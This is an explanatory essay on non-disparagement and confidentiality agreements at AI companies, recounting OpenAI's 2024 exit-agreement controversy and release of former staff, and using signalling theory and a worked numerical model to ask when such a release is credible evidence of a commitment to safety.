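# Releasing AI Employees from Non-Disparagement Agreements as a Credibility Signal

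## What these agreements forbid and why outsiders care

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids someone from criticising a company, even if the criticism is true or only an opinion. American employers often include one in the agreements they offer departing staff. The AI industry's use of these clauses became a public controversy in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was pressing departing employees to sign one or lose shares they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the clauses. A few weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), which asked every advanced AI company to stop using such clauses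 to forbid criticism about risks.

Some companies have since released people from the non-disparagement clause. Outsiders may take this release as a sign that a company is serious about safety. Whether they should do so depends a good deal on what the clause forbids and what other contracts still forbid without it.

### One remark, four legal duties

A safety researcher who has left an AI company might want to say publicly that testing was rushed before a launch. That is an opinion. The facts supporting it might be that the company had planned four weeks of safety tests and the team got five days. The researcher also knows technical details, such as the code that ran the tests.

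The non-disparagement clause forbids the opinion. It covers much more than defamation law, though people often confuse the two. Rubin and Groot (2025), in *Practical Policies*, a podcast by two lawyers who represent employers, explain that defamation requires a false statement of fact, so truth is a complete defence and a plain opinion is safe. They draft non-disparagement clauses "generously", to cover both facts and opinions. The researcher would therefore breach the clause by saying that five days was too short, even if every colleague agreed. Courts do enforce such clauses. The National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses* describes a Georgia case in which former employees had accurately told others that the authorities were investigating their old employer for insurance fraud and other crimes. The state's Court of Appeals still upheld a judgment against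 them because the remarks were disparaging.

A confidentiality agreement (also called a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA) is a promise not to reveal non-public information, and usually not to use it either. It forbids the researcher from revealing the facts that support the opinion. It applies whether or not the information flatters the company, so the researcher could not reveal that testing took five days, or that it took twice as long as planned. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, a commentary by Saunders, one of the letter's signatories, separates public information and personal opinions that reveal nothing confidential from a company's internal discussions and safety work. Only the non-disparagement clause covers the first group, which includes the researcher's opinion.

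The line between disparagement and disclosure is less clear in practice. "Testing was rushed" carries more information from someone who was on the testing team than from a stranger, and a company's lawyer could argue that the remark itself discloses something. The researcher would be safer pointing to published dates, though some contracts overreach and restrict this too. *Beyond Trade Secrecy* (Hrdy and Seaman, 2024) collected employment confidentiality agreements from federal trade-secret lawsuits and found that many claimed to cover publicly available information and almost none had a time limit. Contracts that end up in court may be harsher than most. Judges have refused to enforce some of the broadest, but a departing employee cannot count on that.

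Trade-secret law covers less information, and it binds people whether or not they have signed anything. The U.S. Code (2021) defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. The test code might well qualify, but the five-day figure almost certainly would not, since no competitor could build anything with it. In most cases, then, trade-secret law does not stop the researcher from sharing the opinion or the facts behind it. A broad confidentiality agreement can forbid more. In Saunders's example, an employee under such an agreement cannot tell outsiders that people inside the company openly say they do not care whether its AI systems make fair decisions, although this reveals nothing about how the technology works.

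The document that a leaver signs usually also contains a release of claims, in which the leaver gives up the right to sue the company over what happened during the job. This release doesn't restrict speech, so the researcher could sign one and still talk about the five days if nothing else prevented it. It differs from a release from a non-disparagement clause, in which the company gives up its right to enforce that clause. Groot finds that employers care most about the release of claims and the non-disparagement clause in a separation agreement, which is why the two so often appear together.

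A company can therefore drop the non-disparagement clause and keep the confidentiality agreement. The researcher may then say that testing was rushed, but may not reveal the confidential evidence for that claim.

### Hidden clauses and mutual clauses

Some agreements forbid the signer to reveal that they exist. *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements*, a policy memo by Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues (2022), reports that NDAs often include this term. When a company hides a non-disparagement clause this way and a journalist asks the researcher, "Are you free to criticise your old employer?", an honest answer would breach the agreement. If the researcher says nothing, the journalist cannot tell whether they have no complaint or have signed a promise not to make one.

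A mutual non-disparagement clause binds the company as well as the departing employee. Departing employees often ask for one, but employers' lawyers dislike it because a company acts through all its staff. Groot imagines an intern who has never heard of the agreement making a remark in a bar and putting the whole company in breach. She prefers that the company promise only to instruct a few named people not to disparage the departing employee. According to the National Law Review, many employers asked for a mutual clause may choose to drop the non-disparagement language altogether.

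### What a leaver gets for signing

Arnow-Richman and colleagues find secrecy terms in the forms that new staff must sign, company policies and codes of conduct, severance agreements, and dispute settlements. They cite estimates that an NDA or similar restriction binds between 33% and 57% of American workers, and 73% of those in computer or mathematical jobs. Employment contracts can also include non-disparagement clauses, but employers mostly want them for when employees leave. Groot notes that current employees already owe a duty of loyalty, and that federal labour law protects their right to talk about pay and working conditions.

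Non-disparagement clauses usually appear in the exit agreement that a company asks a departing employee to sign. Often this is part of a severance deal, in which the company pays for the signature. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, explains in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements* that a contract needs "consideration", meaning something of value to which the person is not already entitled. A company can therefore offer a lump sum in exchange for a waiver of the right to sue, but it cannot count holiday pay that the employee has already earned. The sums are ordinarily modest. Fortune (2024), describing people under such contracts in many trades, mentions separation deals worth a few months' salary.

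Under those terms, a researcher who would rather stay free to speak can decline to sign and lose only the extra money. Many people will take the money, and the offer is no reason to think the company sinister. The stakes are different when a company puts at risk something the departing employee already owns, as OpenAI did.

### Why equity gives a company so much leverage

At a private AI company, the asset an employee already owns is mostly equity, meaning shares or units that work much like shares. Employees earn it in instalments by staying, and the part already earned is called vested equity. Companies pay this way because granting shares uses none of the cash they need for computing, and because the instalments give scarce engineers a reason not to leave for a rival. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's stock-based pay for 2025 averaged $1.5 million for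 each of its roughly 4,000 employees, which is far more than a few months' salary.

Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, because no stock exchange lists them. Staff typically wait for a tender offer, a sale on terms that the company controls. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reports an estimate that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had sold about $14 billion of shares in five years. OpenAI alone had run at least eight sales. Wilson also explains that employees may owe tax on their shares before they can sell any to pay it. OpenAI has since completed another tender offer, of about $7 billion, which 李 describes in *IPO前再套现* ("Cashing out again before the IPO") as open to current and former employees.

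A company that runs the only practical market for its shares can pressure departing employees in two ways. It can threaten to cancel their vested equity, or it can let them keep the equity but exclude them from the next share sale. Employees who are excluded still own their shares but may be unable to sell them for years.

A stock-market listing weakens that second threat, because shareholders can eventually sell to anyone. Anthropic closed its initial public offering on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), while OpenAI had not yet gone public, as Palazzolo notes in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*. The sums at stake have not shrunk, and Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, cites reports that about 5,300 Anthropic employees together hold $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each,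 though individual holdings surely vary widely.

### Why anyone outside should mind

Outsiders have more reason to care about safety testing at an AI company than about most workplace grievances, because the risks fall on people outside the company while the evidence is inside it. Outsiders can see the launch date and whatever test results the company chose to publish, but only an insider could see that four weeks of testing had become five days. The Right to Warn letter's central complaint is that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how good their protections are, and that in 2024 they had only weak duties to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Bullock and Arnold go further and argue that often only the people who built a model will know enough to identify its risks.

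Other industries offer some support for relying on insiders. According to figures cited in AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Fraud is an imperfect comparison because it is illegal by definition and auditors know roughly what to look for in the accounts. There is less agreement on what adequate testing of a new AI model looks like, which probably makes the judgement of the people who did the testing more valuable.

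Some evidence also suggests that secrecy contracts keep people quiet. Arnow-Richman and colleagues describe research on Glassdoor, a website where workers review their employers. In states with stricter limits on NDAs, workers were 16% more likely to give a one-star review, wrote 8% more about the drawbacks of the job, and discussed harassment 22% more often. States differ in other ways too, and these were ordinary employers, so the numbers are at best a rough guide to an AI laboratory. Lawsuits seem to play only a small part in the contracts' effect. Groot knew of just two recent non-disparagement cases in Massachusetts that had led to damages, one of around $10,000 and the other closer to $100,000. She thinks the clauses work mainly by making people hesitate to speak.

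Ordinary whistleblower law leaves much of this problem unsolved because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers break no law. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own tests show that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, misdescribes the test results in public, and launches. They consider it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, and an employee who reported it in confidence to the government might have no remedy if the company then fired them. California's general whistleblower statute, the most important one for staff at the leading AI companies, covers only violations of law and, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out, only reports made to the government or inside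 the company. It would not cover the researcher's remark, because rushing a test is probably legal and the remark is addressed to the public. In August 2026, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) were still urging Congress to fill the gap in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

The silence also hurts well-run companies. Arnow-Richman and colleagues observe that NDAs make it hard for good employers to stand out, because bad ones can hide their flaws. Similarly, if two AI companies both forbid their former staff to criticise them and no criticism appears, outsiders can't tell the one that tested its model for four weeks from the one that tested for five days. A careful company therefore has a reason to let its people talk. A careless one may also see advantages in appearing to do so, particularly if the confidentiality agreement stays in force and the company still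 controls the next share sale. Giving up the power to forbid criticism may therefore not show outsiders which kind of company they are looking at.

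## OpenAI's exit agreements and the reversal of May 2024

OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement clauses six days after a journalist revealed the clauses. Whether that decision is evidence of a commitment to safety depends on what the company had asked them to sign and how much it would have changed without the publicity. The terms are fairly clear because the contracts leaked, but people still disagree about what the company's leaders knew.

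### How staff could lose units they had earned

OpenAI employees often got most of their expected pay as equity, according to Vox, the news site that broke the story. The equity was units in a holding company, governed by OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC*, dated 10 April 2023. Under the standard schedule, an employee earned no units during the first year, a quarter of the grant on the first anniversary, and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three years.

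People who left OpenAI had 60 days to sign a general release of claims covering everything up to their departure, or they lost all their units, even vested ones. The loss was backdated to the day they left, and they had to return any money paid out on the units since then. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". OpenAI accepted only a few limits on what it could demand, such as letting people keep their right to sue over anything that happened after they left.

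This condition doesn't mention criticism, and the non-disparagement clause came later, in the exit papers. An employee who read the condition carefully would have expected to eventually give up some possible lawsuits, and many people would think that a fair trade for a large block of equity.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told staff that the provision on cancelling equity had been in place since 2019. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, dates the practice to 2017 in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, but Kwon was better placed to know.

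### What the exit papers demanded

When an employee resigned in 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The agreement, titled "General Release", included the expected waiver, which was very broad and covered claims over unpaid bonuses, discrimination and whistleblowing.

It also contained much that a release of claims does not need. In paragraph 14 the leaver promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The promise had no end date and also protected the company's officers, directors, equity holders and lawyers, among others. OpenAI made no similar promise about the leaver. A safety researcher who told a newspaper that the company had rushed its tests would have struggled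 to argue that the clause did not cover the remark.

Paragraph 10 required the leaver to keep the agreement's terms "completely confidential" forever. With a few legal exceptions, they could discuss the terms only with a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or immediate family. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who obtained the papers, understood the restriction to be broader. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it.

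Former employees who signed and later criticised the company could still lose their equity, just as those who never signed could. If OpenAI proved that a signer had broken the secrecy or non-disparagement terms, paragraph 11 entitled it to take back the equity and recover its legal costs, as well as to seek damages and a court order.

The agreement made exceptions that let leavers give information to government agencies, use labour-law rights that no contract can remove, and talk about sexual harassment. Whistleblowers from OpenAI nevertheless complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, in July 2024. As AIWI records, they alleged that the company's agreements illegally prohibited staff from warning regulators. The leaked version permits such warnings, but the leaver gives up any money that OpenAI might have to pay as a result. None of the exceptions would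 have covered a safety researcher's interview with a newspaper.

In return, the departing employee kept only the vested units. It is doubtful that this counts as consideration, since most employees would say they were already entitled to equity they had earned. OpenAI could reply that the units had always depended on a release, so keeping them was a real benefit. That is a reasonable defence of the waiver of claims but a much weaker one of the non-disparagement clause, because the condition on the units concerned only legal claims. To defend the clause, OpenAI would have had to argue that its right to an "acceptable" release included the right to add a lifelong restriction on speech.

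### Seven days to sign

The letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign the general release, but the release became void if they did not sign it within seven days. By signing, they also confirmed that they were acting without duress and that they either had a lawyer or had chosen not to hire one.

In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, which is very little time to find an employment lawyer and get advice on a contract worth millions of dollars. When one departing employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that it was "just doing things by the book". Vox consulted four experts in employment and labour law about that claim. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes,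 called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Most people gave in and signed. When one person refused and took legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat, warning him in later papers that he would be shut out of future share sales if he did not sign. He said the company had a "legal retaliation toolbox". OpenAI may have changed the threat because its lawyers doubted they could defend a cancellation, but the surviving correspondence does not show whether this was the reason.

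### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had resigned. In a comment on 11 May, he added that he had refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement and had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million, and TIME puts it at roughly $2 million.

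"I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future," he wrote, adding that he was not yet sure what he would want to say. Even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

Kokotajlo's refusal made the story much easier to report. The secrecy term in paragraph 10 bound only people who signed, so he could say publicly that OpenAI had asked him to sign an agreement and what it would cost him to refuse. Former colleagues who had signed could not confirm this without putting their own units at risk.

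It is less clear whether he ever lost the equity. Piper wrote that he had to surrender it, while OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units. Both may have been honest. If his employment ended in April, his 60 days had not run out when he wrote his comment or when Vox published, so he could have considered the money lost before OpenAI formally cancelled anything. According to AIWI, Piper later said that OpenAI contacted him within three hours of her article's publication.

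### Six days in May

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike left the company on Tuesday 14 May 2024. They had co-led the team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike announced his departure with only the words "I resigned", and outsiders began to speculate about why former employees said so little. Leike gave his reasons that Friday, writing that safety had lost out to new products.

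Piper published her first report on the same Friday, 17 May. She had seen the exit agreement and described the lifelong ban on criticism, the secrecy term and the threat to vested equity. OpenAI had not answered her request for comment before publication, but a spokesperson told her afterwards that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The statement did not match the exit letter, in which OpenAI told leavers that they had to sign to keep their units.

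Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X the next day. Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, reported that Altman said the company had never used the provision and that he had not known about it. Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he was embarrassed. He also said OpenAI was already changing its exit paperwork.

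This apology did little for people who had already signed. Altman promised not to take equity from those who *refused* a non-disparagement agreement. He did not say that those who had accepted one could now speak, or that OpenAI would give up its contractual right to recover their units if they did. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI*, written before the company went further, that the only relief on offer was to contact Altman privately. Former employees would have had to ask the chief executive for permission to criticise his company, and nervous ones might reasonably have been unwilling to.

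Vox published its second report, with the leaked documents, on Wednesday 22 May. It included a new commitment from OpenAI to contact former employees who had signed the standard agreement and release them. OpenAI issued a fuller statement that evening and sent its memo to former staff on Thursday 23 May.

The release therefore followed two rounds of exposure. After the first, OpenAI apologized and made a promise about equity. It offered a general release from the non-disparagement clauses only when Vox was about to publish, or had just published, documents that cast doubt on the apology.

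### What the signatures show

In his apology, Altman wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Thirteen months earlier, in April 2023, he had signed the holding company's agreement, which allowed vested units to be cancelled. All three signatures on the page that Vox examined are his.

Altman's signatures do not prove his denial false if "this" meant what was happening to departing employees. Chief executives sign long documents that their lawyers have drafted, and the clause comes about fifty pages in and requires only a general release of claims. Altman could have approved the clause, or even read it, without learning that staff in another department were using it to obtain promises of silence.

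But Altman's post also referred to the provision on "potential equity cancellation", and he had signed a document that contained such a provision. He may have forgotten the clause or never noticed it, but when Vox asked OpenAI whether and how such terms had entered the agreement without his knowledge, the company did not answer directly.

Kwon's position is harder to defend. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, he wrote that "the team did catch this ~month ago" and took the blame for how long it had gone on. Yet his signature, as general counsel, is on the exit letter that made departing employees' vested units depend on their signing. The letter is short and states the condition in one plain sentence, so its length is no excuse. Perhaps he signed these letters routinely. He may also have meant that his team had only recently recognised the condition as a problem, even if everyone had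 known it existed.

The general release names Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, as OpenAI's signatory, and Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, signed the letter alongside Kwon. Because at least three senior people put their names to exit papers containing the threat or the ban on criticism, it is hard to attribute the arrangement to an overzealous junior lawyer.

OpenAI's claim that it never took back any equity has held up better. Vox, which had hundreds of pages of leaked documents, reported threats but no cancellations. The company's later statement referred to people who "didn't sign the departure documents", which implies that some had refused and kept their units. Former employees couldn't have known this when deciding whether to sign. A threat that persuades nearly everyone rarely has to be carried out, so the absence of cancellations is a poor measure of the pressure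 people were under.

Later litigation has added testimony about Altman's honesty, but little about the exit terms. In April 2025 twelve former employees tried to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from its non-profit origins. In a declaration filed with their brief and reported by Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements and how involved he was in them. According to Futurism, the declaration described a company-wide meeting at which Altman denied knowing about the clause, shortly before Vox published the documents with his signature.

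Markov's account is useful because it shows that Altman made the denial to his own staff as well as on social media. Its evidence that the denial was false seems to be the same signatures that Vox had already published. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a direct competitor, by the time he made the declaration. The judge refused to accept the former employees' brief, partly because it made factual claims when the court was deciding legal questions, so nobody tested his account at that stage.

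Musk's case reached trial in 2026. Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026) describes testimony in May by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Asked whether she had found Altman candid and truthful by the autumn of 2023, she answered "not always". She also testified that he had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had approved skipping certain safety procedures. Her testimony gives some reason to be cautious about Altman's unsupported claims, but it is not evidence of what he knew about the exit agreements. The best evidence of that remains the documents from 2023 and 2024.

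### The terms of the release

CNBC (2024) saw the 23 May memo that OpenAI addressed to each former employee and shared with current staff. OpenAI began the memo by acknowledging that the person "may have been informed" that they had to sign a general release, including a non-disparagement provision, to keep their vested units. This wording is rather mild, given that OpenAI had set out the condition in its own exit letter.

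The memo then stated that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the recipient had signed. OpenAI also promised not to enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms the person might have signed. (A non-solicitation term typically bars departing employees from recruiting former colleagues or pursuing the company's customers.) These commitments went well beyond Altman's apology. Someone who had signed in 2022 now had a written assurance, whether or not it was legally binding, that OpenAI would not cancel their units over criticism or enforce the clause by other means.

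In its statement to the press, OpenAI said it would also remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It apologised for "only changing this language now" and said that the old language "doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be". In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), Kwon apologised separately for the distress caused to people who had worked hard for the company.

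The exception for mutual clauses has a sensible reason. If OpenAI released the former employee but remained bound itself, it would lose its own protection from disparagement and get nothing in return. If it cancelled both promises, the former employee would lose a protection they might have wanted. OpenAI could still have offered these people a choice, but the statement did not mention one.

The exception could be important even if it covers few people. Employers usually grant mutual clauses only to people with bargaining power, so those still bound probably included senior figures who had left on difficult terms. Some of them may have known more about the company's major safety decisions than the average departing employee. OpenAI did not say in its statement how many such agreements existed or who had them. Many people had the impression that OpenAI had freed everyone, but Bloomberg more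 carefully described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. Some observers doubted that every eligible person had received the memo.

The reported terms did not change other parts of the exit papers. Former staff still had to keep the company's information confidential, and those who had signed away their right to sue did not get it back. OpenAI also did not promise to let its critics take part in future share sales. When Vox asked, a spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change.

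### What OpenAI volunteered

The best case for OpenAI is that it had begun to correct the problem before anyone outside the company knew about it. Kwon dated the discovery to about a month before his message, around mid-April 2024, and Altman said the company was already changing the paperwork. If both were right, OpenAI might have stopped threatening the equity of future departing employees even without press coverage.

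Even on this account, the plan seems to have been narrow. Altman's post concerned the provision on cancelling equity. Neither he nor Kwon, in the remarks Vox published, claimed that OpenAI had planned to drop non-disparagement clauses or release people who had already signed them. Nor did they mention any attempt to contact former staff in the month after the discovery. Former staff meanwhile still believed that a critical remark could cost them millions of dollars, and OpenAI, by Kwon's account, knew at least that the provision needed correcting.

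OpenAI faced pressure from its own employees as well as from journalists. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company after the first report, and Bloomberg also reported that employees had been raising concerns. Current employees had a personal interest, because most of them held units and all of them would leave one day. Because OpenAI depended on equity to attract scarce researchers, it had a strong commercial reason to reassure its staff that it would not take the equity back, whatever its leaders thought about public criticism of its safety work.

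OpenAI deserves some credit for how it carried out the release. It wrote to former employees instead of waiting for them to ask, and it also dropped the non-solicitation terms, which had attracted much less attention. Vox, which had been critical of the company, called the new commitments "a huge step forward" from Altman's apology. OpenAI could have stopped at its promise about equity and left the non-disparagement clauses in force, as many American employers do.

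No one can know whether OpenAI would eventually have released its former staff if Kokotajlo had signed and Piper had never seen the papers. But the company had used these terms for about five years, and its leaders described no plan to release people until after Vox had exposed the terms.

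## When a concession tells outsiders something

OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements only after journalists had exposed the contracts. If a company that cared much less about safety would have sent the same release letters that week, the letters are no evidence that OpenAI cares about safety. Economists call this a signalling problem. Political scientists borrowed economists' ideas to explain how governments convince rivals that they mean what they say, and researchers have since applied those ideas to AI companies.

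### Why assurances are weak evidence

Careful and careless AI companies both have good reason to say that they take safety seriously, because saying so requires nothing of them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this kind of message, known as cheap talk, which does not in itself make the sender better or worse off. In the model, an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. Even when some information gets through, the sender in effect divides the possibilities into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in. An AI company might, for example, call its testing "thorough" without giving the number of days.

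How much a company's statements alone can reveal depends on how closely its interests match the public's. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything through statements alone if both sides want the same thing, but nothing if their interests are directly opposed. AI companies and the public fall somewhere between, since both want to avoid a disaster. But a company that gave its testers five days instead of four weeks would rather the public did not know, so its statements about testing will sound just like a careful company's. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that declarations of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own. They would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour, and whether they do depends partly on how easily a company can make them without changing what it does.

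Actions can be more informative. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can see applicants' education but not how productive they will be. In its example, some workers produce 1 for an employer and others produce 2. Education adds nothing to their output, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers only 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units then raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worthwhile for the more productive workers, who spend 0.75, but not for the less productive, who would have to spend 1.5.

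Employers can learn something from a worker's education because education costs less for people who have the quality employers want. LSE's *Signaling and Screening* (2009), a set of lecture notes, presents this as Spence's main point. If an AI company spends $10 million advertising its commitment to safety, the expense does not prove that it is careful, because a careless rival could buy the same advertisements for the same money. A costly signal informs outsiders only if a company without the claimed quality would find it too expensive to copy. Economists call it separation when careful and careless companies act differently, and pooling when they act alike.

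### Binding oneself

Sometimes a party needs to convince others about its future behaviour. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Merely saying so does not bind him. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000. That is more than the house is worth to him, so his claim has become true. Schelling described such tactics as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

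Schelling also explained that a commitment works only if the other side can see it, and that any loophole they can see weakens it. Contracts are often less binding than they look. If a buyer bets a third party that he won't pay above a certain price, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling had a more favourable view of contracts as a way to make promises. He pointed out that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued. This sounds like a burden, but it lets them borrow money and sign contracts with people who would otherwise not trust them. By the same logic, a former employee has more reason to rely on a company's promise not to sue if a court would hold the company to it.

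Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a government to make its intentions believable. It can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by making it more damaging to back down later, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal and do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. He acknowledged that real leaders do not always behave as the model predicts.

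Martin (2010) writes in *International Institutions* that Fearon's distinction between sinking costs and tying hands helped separate signalling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. Sinking costs can reveal what a government already wants, while tying its hands changes what it will have reason to do later.

Governments may be less willing to bind themselves than this theory suggests. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states, during the Cold War and since, have made flexible commitments rather than binding ones because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. A company's lawyers probably also prefer commitments that the company can get out of.

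*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more types by sorting costs by whether they fall now or later and whether they depend on what the sender does next. Installment costs fall due later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs fall now, but the sender can offset them by doing what it said it would. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately but would suffer less in the war it is threatening to fight.

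Quek then tested which signals people believe. He asked 1,707 American adults to rate, from 0 to 6, how likely an imaginary country was to carry out a threat of war over a piece of territory. When the country had tied its hands so that backing down would carry a high cost, the average was 4.91, compared with 4.45 when backing down would cost nothing. A low cost averaged 4.18, which was not significantly different from no cost. Low sunk costs and low installment costs also did no better than no cost, and only low reducible costs did better. The survey asked about a country rather than an AI company, and it measured what people believe rather than what they should believe. Still, it suggests that a company may get little credit for a concession that people can see has a low cost.

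### The price of letting people talk

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. They classed a company's public commitment to test its models as tying hands, building expensive testing facilities as sinking costs, long-term checks on AI systems as installment costs, and investment in models that are easier to interpret as reducible costs.

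One of the CSET researchers' case studies compared two companies' attempts to show they were responsible. OpenAI published a "system card", a document about a model's risks and safety testing, when it launched GPT-4. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company launched a similarly capable product. The researchers classed Anthropic's forgone revenue as an installment cost and thought the delay made its commitment to safety more credible.

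The delay was surely more expensive than a document, but it is hard to know how well it distinguished careful companies from careless ones. Outsiders could not see how much revenue Anthropic lost, and a careless company whose product was not ready would have waited too. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about costs differently than governments do and that not all signals are intentional.

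Releasing staff from a non-disparagement clause initially costs a company even less than a delay, because it only has to write some letters and pay its lawyers. Any serious harm to the company comes later, and only if staff have damaging things to say and decide to say them. This makes the release closest to tying hands in Quek's scheme.

Releasing employees from non-disparagement agreements also resembles the "contingent contract" that Spence described in a later article, which Quek summarises. A seller offers a contract, such as a warranty, whose terms depend on what the buyer eventually discovers about the product. The maker of a reliable washing machine can promise ten years of free repairs at little expense, while the maker of an unreliable one would lose a lot of money. A company that lets its former safety researchers speak makes outsiders a similar offer, provided that the researchers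 know how well the company behaved.

Some of what employees know is about the past, which the company can no longer change. A company that cut four weeks of testing to five days last year has more to fear from releasing employees from their agreements than one that kept to its plan. A company's willingness to release them is therefore evidence about how it has behaved. The release may also affect future behaviour, because managers who expect their staff to talk have a reason not to cut the next round of tests. That is commitment in Fearon's sense, but it is weaker than a president's public threat, because voters can see a president back down but will hear about a shortened test only if someone who was there speaks up.

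### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows when the release would distinguish careful companies from careless ones. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a company gains B = 30 from being believed careful, for example through easier recruitment and friendlier regulators, and loses L = 100 if its staff give damaging testimony. The probability of such testimony is 0.1 at a careful company and 0.6 at a careless one. Outsiders believe a company is careful if it releases its staff and careless if it does not.

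The careful company expects to lose 0.1 × 100 = 10 by releasing its staff and gains 30, so it goes ahead. The careless company expects to lose 0.6 × 100 = 60 for the same gain, so it refuses. Separation requires

0.1L < B < 0.6L,

and here it holds, because 10 < 30 < 60. The release works as a signal even though both companies pay nothing on the day.

Two things can weaken it. Let b be the share of damaging matters that other means still keep quiet, such as a confidentiality agreement. Let r be the chance that the company withdraws the freedom in time to prevent the testimony. The careless company's expected cost is then

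(1 − b)(1 − r) × 60.

If b = 0.3 and r = 0, the cost is 0.7 × 60 = 42, still more than the benefit of 30. The result is the same if r = 0.3 and b = 0. With only one of these loopholes, the careless company keeps refusing and the release stays informative. But if b and r are both 0.3, the cost falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 60 = 29.4, just under the benefit. The careless company then releases its staff too, and this pooling makes the release worthless as a signal.

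After a scandal, refusing also hurts a company through bad press, angry staff and lost recruits. R is the size of that loss. With b and r back at zero, the careless company loses a net 30 if it releases its staff (it gains 30 but loses 60) and loses R if it refuses, so it releases them once R exceeds 30.

| Case | Careful company's cost | Careless company's cost | Value of releasing (B + R) | Who releases staff |
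|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loopholes, no scandal | 10 | 60 | 30 | Careful only |
| b = 0.3 | 7 | 42 | 30 | Careful only |
| r = 0.3 | 7 | 42 | 30 | Careful only |
| b = 0.3 and r = 0.3 | 4.9 | 29.4 | 30 | Both |
| R = 40 | 10 | 60 | 70 | Both |
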